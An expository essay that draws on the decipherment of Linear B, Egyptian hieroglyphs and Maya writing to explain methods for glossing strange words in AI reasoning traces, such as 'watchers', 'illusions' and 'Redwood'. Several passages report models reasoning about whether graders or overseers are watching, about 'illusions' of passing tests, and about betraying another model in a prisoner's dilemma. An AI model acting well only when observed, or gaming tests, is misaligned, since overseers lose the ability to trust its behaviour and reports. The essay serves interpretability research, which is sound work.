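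Place names often survive a change of language, and Greek writers had recorded several from Crete. Ventris used three provisional sound values to look for one of them.

1. Sign 08 was *a*, because it was so common at the beginning of words.
2. Sign 06 looked like Cypriot *na*, so the consonant of its row was *n*.
3. Sign 37 looked like Cypriot *ti*, so the vowel of its column was *i*.

Sign 30 shared a row with sign 06 and a column with sign 37, which made it *ni*. Ventris had not compared sign 30 itself with any Cypriot sign.

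Homer mentions Amnisos. A syllabary can't write *mn* without putting a vowel in between, and in Cypriot spelling the extra vowel copies the one that follows, so the name should be spelled something like *a-mi-ni-so*. Ventris needed a word with 08 first and 30 third, and the only one that fit was 08-73-30-12. If it was Amnisos, 73 had to be *mi* and share a vowel with 30. The grid already had both signs in the same column. With five columns, a random sign would have been in the same column as 30 about one time in five, so the match was encouraging but not conclusive.

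Another very common name, 70-52-12, ended in the same sign. If 12 was *so*, everything in its column had the vowel *o*, including 70 and 52. Sign 52 was also in the row with the consonant *n*. The word was therefore *?o-no-so*, and *k* would make it *ko-no-so*, or Knossos. As a rough guide, if a sign were equally likely to be in any of five columns and thirteen rows, two given signs would both be in the *o* column, with the second also in the *n* row, only once in 5 × 5 × 13 = 325 cases. Ventris could choose among many words and place names, which weakens the evidence, but this was the name he had most reason to expect at Knossos.

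The relevant part of the grid now looked like this. An asterisk marks a value that came from a resemblance to a Cypriot sign or from a place name. The other values follow from the signs' positions in the grid.

| | *i* | *o* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 37 ti* | 05 to | |
| *s* | 41 si | 12 so* | 31 sa |
| *n* | 30 ni | 52 no | 06 na* |
| *m* | 73 mi* | | |
| *k* | | 70 ko* | |

A third name, 69-53-12, had *i* as its second vowel and ended in *so*. Ventris suggested *tu-li-so*, for the town of Tulissos, but he was less confident because 69 was a rare sign that he hadn't placed on the grid.

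He then tried the values on a word that wasn't a place name. Scribes at Knossos wrote the name of one commodity as 70-53-57-14-52, while those at Pylos wrote 70-53-25-01-06. According to the grid, the last two signs had the same consonants in both spellings, but the vowel was *o* at Knossos and *a* at Pylos. Ventris read the Knossos word as approximately *ko-ri-ja-to-no* and recognised coriander, which is *koriannon* or *koriandron* in Greek. This supported his values more than it supported the idea that the language was Greek, since the Greeks probably borrowed the word from another language.

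The rest of the triplet was better evidence for Greek. *A-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja* match the Greek adjectives *Amnisios* and *Amnisia* if the scribes left out final *s*. The two words for "total" became *to-so* and *to-sa*, which fit Greek words for "so much" and "so many".

Cowley's words for children, 70-42 and 70-54, both began with *ko-*. The only Greek word for "boy" that fits is *koros*. Scholars had already worked out by comparing dialects that its oldest form was *korwos*, with the feminine *korwa*, "girl". Ventris saw that *ko-wo* and *ko-wa* could spell these two words if scribes also left out *r* before another consonant.

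This reading also corrected the grid. If 42 was *wo*, it belonged in the *o* column, where 10 had been. The endings 10, 42 and 75 then became *-u*, *-wo* and *-we*, always after *e*. They resemble the endings of a class of Greek nouns in *-eus*, whose old genitive ends in *-ewos*. Ventris had noticed the similarity the previous November but had not followed it up.

Ventris still warned that this line of work might "dissipate itself in absurdities". Within weeks he had found so many more Greek words that he announced the decipherment on BBC radio. A newly excavated tablet about tripods confirmed it the next year.

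### The arithmetic of the grid

If every sign had an unrelated sound, each would be a separate problem. On a grid, the sign in row *r* and column *k* has the value

sign(r, k) = consonant(r) + vowel(k)

so the unknowns are the sounds of the rows and columns. The basic signs of Linear B fit a grid of five vowels and thirteen rows, one of which is for plain vowels and has no consonant. It has 5 × 13 = 65 places but only 5 + 13 = 18 labels. The sound of one sign supplies two labels, and thirteen well-chosen signs, one in each row and with every column represented, would supply them all.

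The number of possible solutions shrinks even more. Imagine that someone knew which sixty-five syllables the script contained but not which sign stood for which. Without a grid, there would be 65! ways to match them, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰. With a complete and correct grid, only the order of the rows and columns would be in doubt:

13! × 5! ≈ 7.5 × 10¹¹

Ventris's grid was neither complete nor correct, so these figures show the greatest help he could have had from it.

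The same connections make a wrong guess harder to defend. In a 1954 lecture that Palaima quotes, Ventris said that every assumed value starts a "chain reaction" among the signs in its row and column, and he credited Kober with this method. A scholar who changes the value of sign 12 to rescue one reading must also change *si* in the adjectives, *sa* in the feminine "total", and the vowels of *ko* and *no* in Knossos.

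### What the grid took for granted

The grid depended on a small, stable set of signs. Linear B has fewer than ninety sound-signs, so most of them recur often enough to show patterns in how they were used. The signs also had to work the same way at Knossos and Pylos, or comparing the two spellings of coriander would have been pointless.

The grid also required signs built from shared parts. Learning the Chinese sign for "man" doesn't reveal the sign for "woman", so Chinese characters couldn't be arranged in such a grid. A few rare Linear B signs don't fit either, such as *nwa*, which has two consonants. Kober pencilled it in beside *nu*. The strange words in reasoning traces are more like the Chinese signs. For example, "vantage" and "marinade" share no components that would let a reader work out the meaning of one from a gloss of the other.

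It was just as important that the language was inflected, and in a particular way. Chadwick contrasts Latin with Japanese, where separate syllables follow an unchanged noun, as in *hito-ha*, *hito-no* and *hito-wo*. Kober would have seen a constant stem followed by changing signs there too, and her argument would have wrongly put *ha*, *no* and *wo* in the same row, even though their consonants differ. Ventris considered this possibility but thought it less likely because Japanese nouns all take the same limited set of endings, whereas the words on the tablets changed in several different ways.

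Finally, the method depended on the scribes spelling consistently. The correction of 38 to 28 was informative because scribes normally wrote a name the same way each time, and when they varied the spelling they chose a sign with a similar sound. If they had varied their endings at random, Ventris would have found links between almost every pair of signs and had no reason to put any two in the same row.

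## What patterns of use reveal about a reasoning word

Kober and Ventris worked out how Linear B signs were related by recording where each sign appeared. Readers of reasoning traces can do the same with words, looking for meanings instead of sounds. The method depends on the third condition, regular usage, because readers can learn little from a word's context if the model uses it differently every time.

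### Judging a word by its company

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" tend to occur near the same words. The linguist Zellig Harris argued that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their surroundings differ, and J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Under the distributional hypothesis, as linguists now call this idea, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

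Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate how context can reveal a word's meaning with "ongchoi", a word English borrowed from Cantonese. Suppose a reader learns that ongchoi has leaves, is delicious sautéed with garlic and goes well over rice. Anyone who has seen similar remarks about spinach and chard can guess that it's a leafy green. The guess is right, but the sentences don't show that the plant is related to the morning glory.

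Brunila and LaViolette point out in *What company do words keep?* (2022) that Harris's theory dealt only with how linguistic forms relate to one another, while Firth's also included the wider context. Researchers have both kinds of evidence for reasoning traces, since they know which words the model wrote and which test it was taking.

### A worked example

The simplest calculation uses a table with a row for each word of interest and a column for each context word. Each cell records how often the context word appears nearby, say within four words on either side. The counts then need weighting, because words like "the" appear near almost everything. Jurafsky and Martin's 2024 draft of the same book explains a common weighting called positive pointwise mutual information:

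PPMI(w, c) = max( log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ], 0 )

Here P(w, c) is the share of all counts in the cell for word w and context c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares in that cell's entire row and column. The weight is positive if w and c occur together more often than chance predicts, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a model often writes "ferrymen" in traces that have nothing to do with boats. The counts below are invented, and the weights are in brackets.

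| | the | check | penalise | request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ferrymen | 40 (0) | 12 (0.58) | 6 (0.58) | 2 (0) | 60 |
| graders | 80 (0) | 24 (0.58) | 14 (0.81) | 2 (0) | 120 |
| users | 80 (0) | 4 (0) | 0 (0) | 36 (1.17) | 120 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 300 |

The pair "ferrymen" and "check" accounts for 12 of the 300 counts, or 0.04. Chance alone would give 60/300 × 40/300, or about 0.027. The ratio is 1.5, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.58.

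The weights in each row form a list of numbers, called a vector. The cosine measures how similar two vectors are:

cos(v, w) = Σ vᵢwᵢ / ( √Σvᵢ² × √Σwᵢ² )

The score is 1 if the two rows have the same proportions and 0 if they share no weighted context. "Ferrymen" scores 0.99 with "graders" and 0 with "users". With the raw counts, the scores would be 0.999 and 0.90, because "the" dominates every row and makes all three words look alike.

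A real table has thousands of columns and rarely gives such a clean result. PPMI also gives rare contexts too much weight. If a word has 20 of a million counts, and one of them is with a context word that occurs nowhere else, that single co-occurrence gets a weight of 15.6. Jurafsky and Martin correct for this by raising the context counts to the power of 0.75 before calculating P(c), which makes rare contexts seem less rare and lowers their weights. This matters for o3 because its strange words often appear beside other strange words.

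### What a word's neighbours leave out

The example shows that "ferrymen" belongs to a class of things that check and penalise, and it suggests "graders" as a near-substitute. It doesn't show who or what the ferrymen are. They could be a script that runs hidden tests, employees who read transcripts, or a safety board within the story. More context words might narrow the choice, since people read transcripts and scripts don't. But if two models wrote exactly the same sentences, one meaning a script by "ferrymen" and the other a human reviewer, their tables would be identical, and no calculation from them could tell the two meanings apart.

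Harris (1952), in *Discourse Analysis*, accepted a limit of this kind. His method gave no new information about what individual words meant, and he said that connecting them with anything outside language would require outside information. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, goes further, arguing that under the assumptions of the distributional approach, a word's distribution fully accounts for its linguistic meaning. Even if that's right, a safety researcher needs to know more than linguistic meaning, because a model that behaves well only when it expects a human to read its work poses a different risk from one that behaves well only when it expects a script to check it.

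Opposites are also hard to tell apart, because they often appear near the same words. Cowley could tell that two Linear B words meant "boys" and "girls" but not which was which. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Schoen says that some recent traces use "mania" for something good and "gloom" for its opposite. A model might note that it has no solution, write "gloom" and move on. If both words are brief verdicts on an attempt, a table of nearby words could make them look like synonyms. The reader would have to check earlier in the trace whether the attempt had succeeded.

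The width of the window also affects which words come out as similar. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment with "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words on either side, the most similar words were the names of other fictional schools. With a window of five, they were words from the same books, such as "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". A narrow window is therefore better for finding a word's substitutes, and a wide one for finding its topic.

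Readers of traces have a large advantage over Kober because most of the neighbouring words are plain English. When an odd word groups with "graders", the grouping suggests a meaning. The advantage disappears in a passage like "vantage illusions parted", where the neighbours are odd too. A table might show that these words belong together without connecting any of them to a plain English word.

### Why a table of words is not a grid

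The Linear B grid helped much more than a table like this can. Its signs shared consonants and vowels, so a few known sounds could determine the rest, whereas unrelated words each have a separate meaning. Finding out who the "ferrymen" are gives a hint about other words that group with them but doesn't help explain "marinade".

The relationships are also less exact. Two signs in the same row of a correct grid share a consonant, but a cosine of 0.99 between two words doesn't show which part of their meaning they share. This makes mistakes easier to miss. A wrong value in the grid produced wrong readings across its row and column, whereas a wrong gloss of "vantage" usually doesn't require changing any other gloss.

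Some English words nearly form a grid. Jurafsky and Martin describe an older theory that breaks meanings into features, so that "hen" is chicken, female and adult, while "rooster" differs only in sex. "Mare" and "stallion" would make a second row, and someone who knew the other three words could work out what "stallion" means. Word vectors capture some relationships like this. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to "queen".

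But this works best for common words and for certain relationships, such as countries and their capitals or words and their inflected forms. Even then, the nearest word is usually one of those used in the sum, unless the researcher excludes them. For example, the calculation for "cherry is to red as potato is to what?" returns "potato" or "potatoes" instead of "brown". "Vantage", "marinade" and "illusions" are even less promising, since they have no obvious features in common.

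### Where words share some structure

Recurring phrases can restore some of the lost ability to test a reading, provided that one part of the phrase varies. If "disclaim illusions of oversight" means denying that anyone is watching, then the same reading of "disclaim illusions of" should make sense before other nouns. Any sentence that it turned into nonsense would count against it. The phrase containing "marinade" that o3 repeated 100 times can't be tested this way because its wording never changes.

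Related forms of a word can also help test a gloss. If "overshadow" means "override", that meaning should also work for "overshadows". It fits less easily in "They may test overshadow", where o3 uses the word as a noun. o3 also writes "autop", apparently for anything to do with the software that runs and scores a test, and forms the compounds "autop-run" and "autop grader". The gloss "automated test" would fit both compounds.

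Words that replace one another in the same slot are more useful but riskier. Harris gives the example of a text in which the trees turn "about the middle of autumn" in one sentence and "about the end of October" in another, and he treats the two dates as equivalent within that text. If the first frost comes after the middle of autumn and people start heating after the end of October, the frost and the heating also become equivalent. Harris explains that equivalence doesn't imply the same meaning, and warns that without safeguards such chains could make everything equivalent to everything else. For traces, it is safest to keep chains short and within a single text.

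Contrasts can be as informative as substitutions. Schoen describes traces from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. The model reasons that "myself" is probably playing against ChatGPT, that ChatGPT's training will make it cooperate, and that "myself" can therefore betray it, so the two names can't be synonyms there. Schoen's best guess is that "Myself" refers to the persona that writes the reasoning, not the one that answers the user. The phrase "Myself (analysis channel)" in a trace from OpenAI's study supports this, since the analysis channel is the part of the output reserved for reasoning. nostalgebraist is less sure, having found many uses that could just as well be "I" or "we". Both may be right, since the distinction matters more in a game with two players.

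A word's position in the trace can also show what it does, much as the Linear B words for "total" stood in front of a sum. Schoen says that "let's craft" tends to appear when a model is getting ready to answer, sometimes in phrases about sending a message to the final channel. "Write up" is a reasonable gloss. The phrase seems to have lasted through several generations of models, which makes the gloss more useful than one for a word that soon disappears.

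### The case of "Redwood"

GPT-5 may have been using "Redwood" in a wider sense when it attributed tests to Redwood Research, though METR thought it was naming the wrong organisation. In the five scenarios that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied with o3, "Redwood" was more common than "OpenAI". Its rate varied by scenario and reached about one use per 2,900 reasoning tokens, according to a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*.

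It helps to know how many scenarios a word appears in, as well as how often it appears. Jurafsky and Martin note that "Romeo" and "action" each occur 113 times in Shakespeare's 37 plays, but "Romeo" occurs in one play and "action" in 31. Similarly, a strange word that appears in only one scenario may refer to something in that scenario's story, while a word that appears in several is more likely to refer to something they have in common. The use of "Redwood" varied across o3 scenarios but was generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

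This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five scenarios were alignment tests. Almost any word the model used often in them would have appeared near words related to deception or evaluation. The evidence would be stronger if "Redwood" also appeared near the same kinds of words in traces about chemistry or ordinary programming.

Some uses don't fit the pattern neatly. "Redwood" also occurs near names like "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety", mostly when the model is recalling "similar tasks" that it may have made up. In those cases it could be a label for a family of tests. In another trace, o3 writes that a dataset "might come from Redwood RL research", an ordinary way to refer to an organisation.

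Patterns of use therefore suggest that "Redwood" refers to some organisation or project connected with safety testing, but they don't settle whether it refers to the real Redwood Research. Sentences that mention several evaluators would help. If a model wrote that a test might come from "Redwood or METR", it would probably be using "Redwood" as a name for one particular group. If it correctly identified a test as Apollo's and still called it a Redwood test, the wider sense would be more likely. Checking the two models separately would also help, because METR was describing GPT-5 and the counts come from o3.

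### Separating several senses

Schoen's team at first hoped to match each strange word with a meaning, but the meanings depended too much on context. Ordinary words can also have several senses, such as "mouse", which can mean a rodent or a computer device. A table with only one row for "mouse" mixes the two senses.

Meaningless uses have the same effect. Schoen estimates loosely that o3's strange words make sense about a third of the time. Suppose that a third of a word's uses exactly match "graders" and the rest come from one kind of loop that shares no contexts with it. If the two groups have vectors of equal length, the cosine between the word and "graders" is

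(1/3) / √( (1/3)² + (2/3)² ) ≈ 0.45

A researcher looking for close matches could easily dismiss the word, although "graders" would be a perfect gloss for every use that meant anything.

Clustering, which means grouping similar items automatically, can separate the uses before anyone tries to gloss them.

1. Collect every use of the word with its surroundings, and keep only one copy of any passage that repeats.
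2. Turn each use into a vector, for example by averaging the vectors of the words around it.
3. Group the uses whose vectors have high cosines with one another.
4. Read a random sample from each group and look for one gloss that fits all of it.

Schoen says that "illusions" makes most sense where it is closest to ordinary English, as in a phrase about illusions of passing a test, where "false impression" would also work. In a trace that the interviewer reads aloud, the model refers to tasks in "previous illusions", where "sessions" would fit better. Another trace has "(makes illusions)" in brackets after a mention of the final reward, with no clear connection to the rest of the sentence. The words directly before and after "illusions" differ in all three, so grouping uses by those words might separate them. A reader could then gloss the first group with some confidence and the second tentatively,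 and leave the third without a gloss.

### When clustering misleads

Clusters may reflect topics instead of senses. If o3 used "vantage" to mean "record" in both a coding task and a survey, the surrounding words would still differ, and a clustering algorithm might split the uses into two senses. Schoen found that the frequencies of the strange words varied a lot between tests, which makes this a real risk. Researchers can reduce it by clustering the uses within each test and then checking whether the same groups appear in other tests.

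Many clustering methods will also divide any set of uses, even a random one, into clusters. Loops are especially misleading because their nearly identical contexts form a tight cluster, which looks like a well-defined sense but is only one phrase repeated. The second condition, that the text carries meaning, therefore needs a separate check.

Schoen says that the blank quotation marks in GPT-5's traces often replace the last word of a sentence, and that word could be almost anything. Grouping the marks might sort the missing words into nouns and verbs, but it wouldn't reveal a meaning for the marks themselves, which may not have one.

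Word vectors can also change from one run to the next. Jurafsky and Martin warn that some methods start from random numbers, and that a few documents can strongly influence the outcome. They recommend repeating the calculation on random samples of the documents and averaging the results. A sense that depends on three unusual traces would then show up in only some of the samples.

Sometimes it's better to choose the categories in advance. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, for example, sorted uses of "watchers" by whether the word referred to something inside or outside the story. Clustering might have missed the distinction they cared about, since a grader inside the story and one outside it can both check answers. But two fixed categories leave no room for a sense nobody expected.

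A word's sense may also last for only one trace. Schoen compares the reasoning to the shorthand people use in notes on their phones, and a person may abbreviate something one way today and another way next week. Harris's approach of analysing one text at a time would suit such writing, but most traces contain too few examples of a given word. Even at its highest reported rate, "Redwood" would appear only three or four times in a trace of 10,000 tokens.

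## Translations, names and pictures as anchors for Egyptian and Maya writing

Context can show that "ferrymen" check and penalise things without showing who they are. Decipherers of ancient scripts got past the same limit by using outside anchors, such as the Cretan place names that Ventris used. The work on Egyptian and Maya writing shows what other anchors can do, and that scholars can have a good anchor for decades without knowing how to use it.

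### The Rosetta Stone

Knowledge of Egyptian hieroglyphs died out in the fourth and fifth centuries AD. In July 1799 a French officer found a slab near Rosetta with a decree of 196 BC written in hieroglyphs, demotic (a more cursive Egyptian script) and Greek. A full translation of the Greek came out in 1803, so scholars knew roughly what the hieroglyphic text meant almost twenty years before anyone could read it.

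Damage to the stone was one obstacle, since only the last fourteen lines of hieroglyphs survive. A larger one was that most scholars, following Greek and Roman writers, wrongly thought each hieroglyph expressed an idea and had nothing to do with sound. Anyone who believed this would try to match signs with the ideas in the Greek text, and most of the matches would fail.

Names were an exception, because a translator normally keeps the sound of a name. Some hieroglyphs on the stone are inside an oval ring, or cartouche, which scholars suspected marked a royal name. The only royal name that survives in the hieroglyphic part is Ptolemy's. The English scientist Thomas Young matched its signs with sounds and got several right, but he thought the Egyptians spelled by sound only in foreign names.

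The French scholar Jean-François Champollion compared Ptolemy's name with a second name, on an obelisk from Philae. A Greek inscription on the obelisk's base mentioned a Ptolemy and a Cleopatra, and one of the obelisk's cartouches seemed to contain Cleopatra's name.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | p | t | o | l | m | y | s | | |
| Cleopatra | k | l | e | o | p | a | t | r | a |

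If the signs stood for sounds, the *l*, *o* and *p* in Cleopatra's name should match those in Ptolemy's, and the sixth and ninth signs of Cleopatra's name should match each other. They did, but the *t* differed because the scribes had used a loaf in one name and a hand in the other. Champollion concluded that these two signs had the same sound. Together the names gave him values for twelve signs.

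Both names were Greek, so Young could still have been right about native words. But Champollion had counted 1,419 hieroglyphs against 486 words in the matching part of the Greek, far too many for each sign to stand for a word. In September 1822 he looked at the cartouches of native Egyptian kings from much earlier. One had a picture of the sun, a sign he couldn't yet read, and then the *s* of Ptolemy twice.

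Champollion knew Coptic, the latest form of Egyptian, which Christians in Egypt wrote in an alphabet based on Greek. The Coptic word for "sun" is *re*, so a name beginning with a picture of the sun suggested Ramesses, a king known from ancient historians. The middle sign in the name would then be *m* or *ms*. The same sign appears on the Rosetta Stone where the Greek mentions a birthday, and the Coptic for "give birth" is *mise*. It also follows a picture of an ibis, the bird of the god Thoth, in the name of Thutmose.

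So the Egyptians mixed word-signs and sound-signs in their own names too. The translation, the names and Coptic each supplied part of the evidence, and Champollion could combine them only after he gave up the idea that hieroglyphs did not represent sounds.

### Landa's "alphabet"

Maya scribes were still using their script when the Spanish conquered Yucatán in the sixteenth century. Diego de Landa, who led the Franciscans there, burned many of their books because he thought they contained only superstition and lies of the devil. But a manuscript based on his writings contains the most important key to the script, a list of 27 signs labelled with Spanish letters.

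The French priest Brasseur de Bourbourg discovered the manuscript in 1863 and took the list for a real Maya alphabet. In 1880, Philipp Valentini called the list a Spanish fabrication. The Penn Museum's *Maya Hieroglyphs* reports that Ernst Förstemann, the librarian who published one of the surviving Maya books, concluded the same year that attempts to spell out Maya texts with the list had produced very little.

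Both views depended on the assumption that the labels were letters. Landa had apparently read out the names of the letters, and the scribe, who didn't write with an alphabet, had answered with signs for the syllables he heard. Zender reconstructs the exchange letter by letter. These are some of the clearer cases:

| Spanish letter | Name the scribe heard | Syllable he wrote |
|---|---|---|
| c | *çe* | se |
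| d | *de* | te |
| h | *hache* | che |
| l | *ele* | le |
| n | *ene* | ne |
| q | *cu* | ku |

Maya has no *d*, so the scribe heard that letter's name as *te*. When a letter's name had two syllables, he wrote only the second. He had already given three signs for *a*, and Zender suspects that someone then asked him to give no more than one sign per letter.

Landa's examples show the same confusion. To get the scribe to write *le*, "noose", he seems to have said the names of its letters, *ele* and *e*, and then the whole word. The scribe wrote down everything he heard, and Landa had to explain why a word with two letters needed so many signs.

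The list was therefore a real anchor, but its labels were wrong. A reader who took the *che* sign for a plain *h* would misread every word containing it, and might reasonably decide the list was worthless.

Another part of the manuscript correctly labels the signs for the eighteen Maya months with their names in Yucatec, the Maya language of the region. Some of the signs came from an older period, when the months had different names, so a scribe had added signs for the Yucatec sounds. For example, the first month, Pop, has *po-po* in front of the old sign.

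The surviving manuscript is a later copy that several people worked on. Zender still trusts the signs because the manuscript's corrections look like those of someone copying an older document, and the month signs agree with ones carved centuries earlier.

### Turkeys and dogs

In *Древняя письменность Центральной Америки* ("Ancient Writing of Central America"), the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov (1952) worked out how to use the list. He had studied Egyptology, and he expected Maya writing to combine word-signs, sound-signs and silent signs that show what kind of thing a word refers to, as Egyptian and Chinese writing do. He thought the scholars who had long argued over whether Maya signs stood for ideas or sounds were wrong to assume they had to choose one.

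Knorozov tested Landa's values on the names of animals. The surviving Maya books often have a short text above a picture. The zoologist Glover Allen and the Mayanist Alfred Tozzer had identified the animals in these books in 1910, so Knorozov didn't have to decide for himself what the pictures showed.

1. Two signs appear above a turkey in the Madrid Codex. The first is Landa's *ku*. One Yucatec word for "turkey" is *kutz*, so the second sign should contain *tz*.
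2. The *tz* sign also comes first in a pair that regularly appears above dogs. The other sign in that pair is one of Landa's signs for *l*.
3. The second pair therefore has the consonants *tz* and *l*. Colonial dictionaries of Yucatec give *tzul* as a word for "dog".

A rough calculation shows why this is good evidence. Knorozov later counted twenty consonants in Maya, which can form 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs. If the values were wrong and every pair was equally likely, the chance of getting the consonants of *tzul* would be 1 in 400. The language has at least two other words for "dog", *pek'* and *ook*, and either would also have looked like a success, so the chance of an apparent success would be about 3 in 400. The true chance was probably higher, because some consonants are more common than others and Knorozov chose which examples to publish.

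Scholars had known since 1876 that the second pair meant "dog", because Léon de Rosny had noticed that it kept appearing with pictures of dogs. But the pictures couldn't show how the two signs expressed that meaning. Many commentators thought the first sign was a drawing of a dog's ribs. Knorozov pointed out that they then took other groups containing that sign as references to dogs, although the pictures below those groups had no dogs in them.

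The turkey passage gave him further support. He read the signs just before *kutz* as *u le*, "its noose", using the word Landa had chosen as an example. The picture shows a turkey caught in a noose that hangs from a tree.

Pictures could also mislead. Knorozov found that the text barely changed above pictures of different actions on some pages of the Dresden Codex, and that nearly identical pictures had different texts on a page of the Madrid Codex. He warned that text and pictures often ran in parallel without having the same content.

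Knorozov gave four reasons for believing his readings. The spelling worked as it did in other scripts of this type, the sounds agreed with Landa's list, the words were ordinary ones from the dictionaries, and their meanings fitted the pictures. The agreement with Landa is weaker evidence than it looks, since Knorozov had used the list to get the readings. The pictures are better evidence because Landa's sound values did not come from them.

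### Silent vowels

Maya words usually end in a consonant, but a syllable sign also contains a vowel. Knorozov (1955) explained in *Письменность древних майя* ("The Writing of the Ancient Maya") that these signs normally keep their vowel at the beginning of a word and lose it at the end. The silent vowel usually matches the vowel before it, a pattern scholars call synharmony.

In 1952 he had written the second sign of "turkey" as *tz*. Under synharmony it should be *tzu*, because the vowel of *kutz* is *u*. The word for "dog" supports this, since it begins with the same sign and the vowel is pronounced there. Zender adds a third word, *buluk*, "eleven", from a calendar passage where the arithmetic requires that number.

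| Word | Signs | Sign with a silent vowel | Where its vowel is pronounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *kutz*, "turkey" | ku-tzu | tzu | *tzul* |
| *tzul*, "dog" | tzu-lu | lu | *buluk* |
| *buluk*, "eleven" | bu-lu-ku | ku | *kutz* |

The signs *ku*, *tzu* and *lu* each lose their vowel in one word and keep it in another. Anyone who changed the value of one sign would have to find new readings for two words, and both readings would have to fit their surroundings.

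The rule has exceptions. Scribes wrote *baak*, "captive", as *ba-ki*, where synharmony would give *ba-ka*. Many specialists now think such a mismatch marks a long or otherwise complex vowel, although they disagree on some details.

### Thompson's opposition

J. Eric S. Thompson, the most influential Mayanist of the time, rejected Knorozov's approach, although he had come close to the right explanation of Landa's list himself. In 1950 he suggested that when Landa asked for *b*, which is called *be* in Spanish, the scribe drew a footprint because *be* is Maya for "road". He also accepted that one of Landa's signs stood for the sound *ti*. But he believed that Maya signs usually represented whole words, occasionally syllables of compound words, and never letters.

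He looked for the meaning of signs in Maya religion and mythology. Like others, he thought the first part of the "dog" pair showed ribs, and he took the second part for a symbol of death. This made sense to him because people in ancient Mexico believed that a dog led its dead master to the underworld. Zender quotes Knorozov's reply that such a reading "cannot help us make sense out of any other hieroglyph". The values Knorozov gave the two signs also had to work in the words for "turkey" and "eleven".

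Scholars had other reasons to be wary of Knorozov. The journal's editors claimed in their introduction to his article that only a Soviet scholar using Marxist-Leninist method could have made such progress. Some of his readings weren't new, and he acknowledged a large debt to Landa and to the American ethnologist Cyrus Thomas, according to RFE/RL's *Yuri Knorozov*. Coe thinks the delay happened mainly because most Mayanists deferred to Thompson.

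In 1960 a group of Soviet mathematicians used a computer to read 64 words in the Maya books, and nearly all their readings agreed with earlier ones. In *The Problem of Deciphering Mayan Writing*, Knorozov took this as a sign that objective studies reach similar results. He also said that the computer's readings contained many errors, a good number of which had appeared in earlier publications. This makes the agreement less impressive, because studies that start from the same assumptions can make the same mistakes.

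### Signs with several values

Knorozov thought that earlier decipherers had overlooked the most important feature of scripts like these, which is that one sign can have several functions. The Egyptian drawing of a house can stand for the word *pr*, "house". In the word for "winter" it represents only the sound *pr*, and at the end of the word for "storehouse" it is silent and indicates that the word refers to a building.

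Maya signs can also be read in more than one way. A drawing of a hand stands for the day name Manik' in a date and for the syllable *chi* elsewhere. The sign read as *ku* in the word for "turkey" also stands for the day Cauac. Thompson accepted *ku* in one word but saw that it didn't fit the day name, and he divided the sign into two variants according to a small detail in the drawing. Knorozov kept it as one sign with more than one use.

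Several signs can also share a sound, like the two Egyptian signs for *t*. Maya scribes had at least six ways to write *u*, which means "his", "her" or "its" before a noun. They could write *balam*, "jaguar", with a jaguar's head alone, with the head and an extra *ba* or *ma*, or entirely in syllables as *ba-la-ma*. The extra syllables help a reader choose between possible readings of the main sign, much as the "nd" in "2nd" shows that the numeral is read "second".

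Such spellings also helped modern scholars read one sign as *kaan*, "snake". Scribes sometimes added *ka* before the sign or *nu* after it, and at least twice they wrote *ka-nu* in its place. Some writers have objected that the sign looks more like a toad or a bat, but Zender replies that its appearance played no part in the decipherment. What a sign depicts is an unreliable guide to its reading, since a drawing of a stairway stands for the verb "ascend" and a drawing of a rat only for the syllable *ch'o*.

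Allowing a sign more than one value makes a decipherment harder to refute, because its author can propose a second value when the first one fails. The substitution of *ka-nu* for the snake sign helps here because the scribes treated the two spellings as equivalent, so the value isn't just a modern scholar's way of rescuing a reading.

### Cities and reigns

While the argument about sounds continued, two scholars worked out what many of the stone inscriptions were about without knowing how to pronounce them. In 1958 Heinrich Berlin described a recurring group of signs in which two small signs stayed much the same and a larger one changed from city to city. He called these groups "emblem glyphs" and suggested that the larger sign identified a city, its ruling family or its territory. Scholars now read the two constant parts as *k'uhul ajaw*, "holy lord", so the whole group is a royal title.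 Berlin couldn't have known this, but he had already linked the emblem glyphs to real cities by comparing inscriptions with the places where they stood.

By the early twentieth century, scholars could read Maya numbers and dates, and many thought the inscriptions dealt mainly with astronomy and the calendar. Tatiana Proskouriakoff used dates in her study of more than forty carved stone slabs, called stelae, at the city of Piedras Negras. According to Archaeology's *Translating Maya History*, the stelae formed seven series, and each series began with one that showed a richly dressed person sitting in a niche above a ladder with footprints going up it.

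Proskouriakoff (1960), in *Historical Implications of a Pattern of Dates at Piedras Negras, Guatemala*, found two special dates in these series. The earliest date in a series fell some years before the first stela, during the previous series, and appeared with a sign that looks like an upturned frog. A later date, close to the time of the first stela, appeared with a sign nicknamed the "toothache" glyph because it looks like a head with a bandage round it.

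An invented example shows what she saw. Suppose that one series has a frog date in year 10, a toothache date in year 35 and its last stela in year 70, and that the next series has a frog date in year 42 and a toothache date in year 71. If the frog marks a birth and the toothache glyph marks the start of a reign, the first series records someone who became ruler at 25 and lived to at least 60, and the second records a successor who became ruler at 29.

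None of the real series of dates was longer than a normal human lifetime, which would be an odd coincidence if the dates recorded astronomical cycles. Proskouriakoff also found no link between these signs and the lunar and calendar meanings other scholars had given the dates. She suggested that the frog date was "something in the nature of a birth or name day" and that each series recorded a reign.

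She also noticed that certain signs in the carvings came straight after the dates. These seemed to be verbs, and the groups of signs that followed them seemed to be names. When the carving showed a figure in a robe or skirt, the name often began with a woman's head, so the figure and the name probably both referred to a woman. She found the frog and toothache signs at other sites too, but no set of reigns as clear as the one at Piedras Negras.

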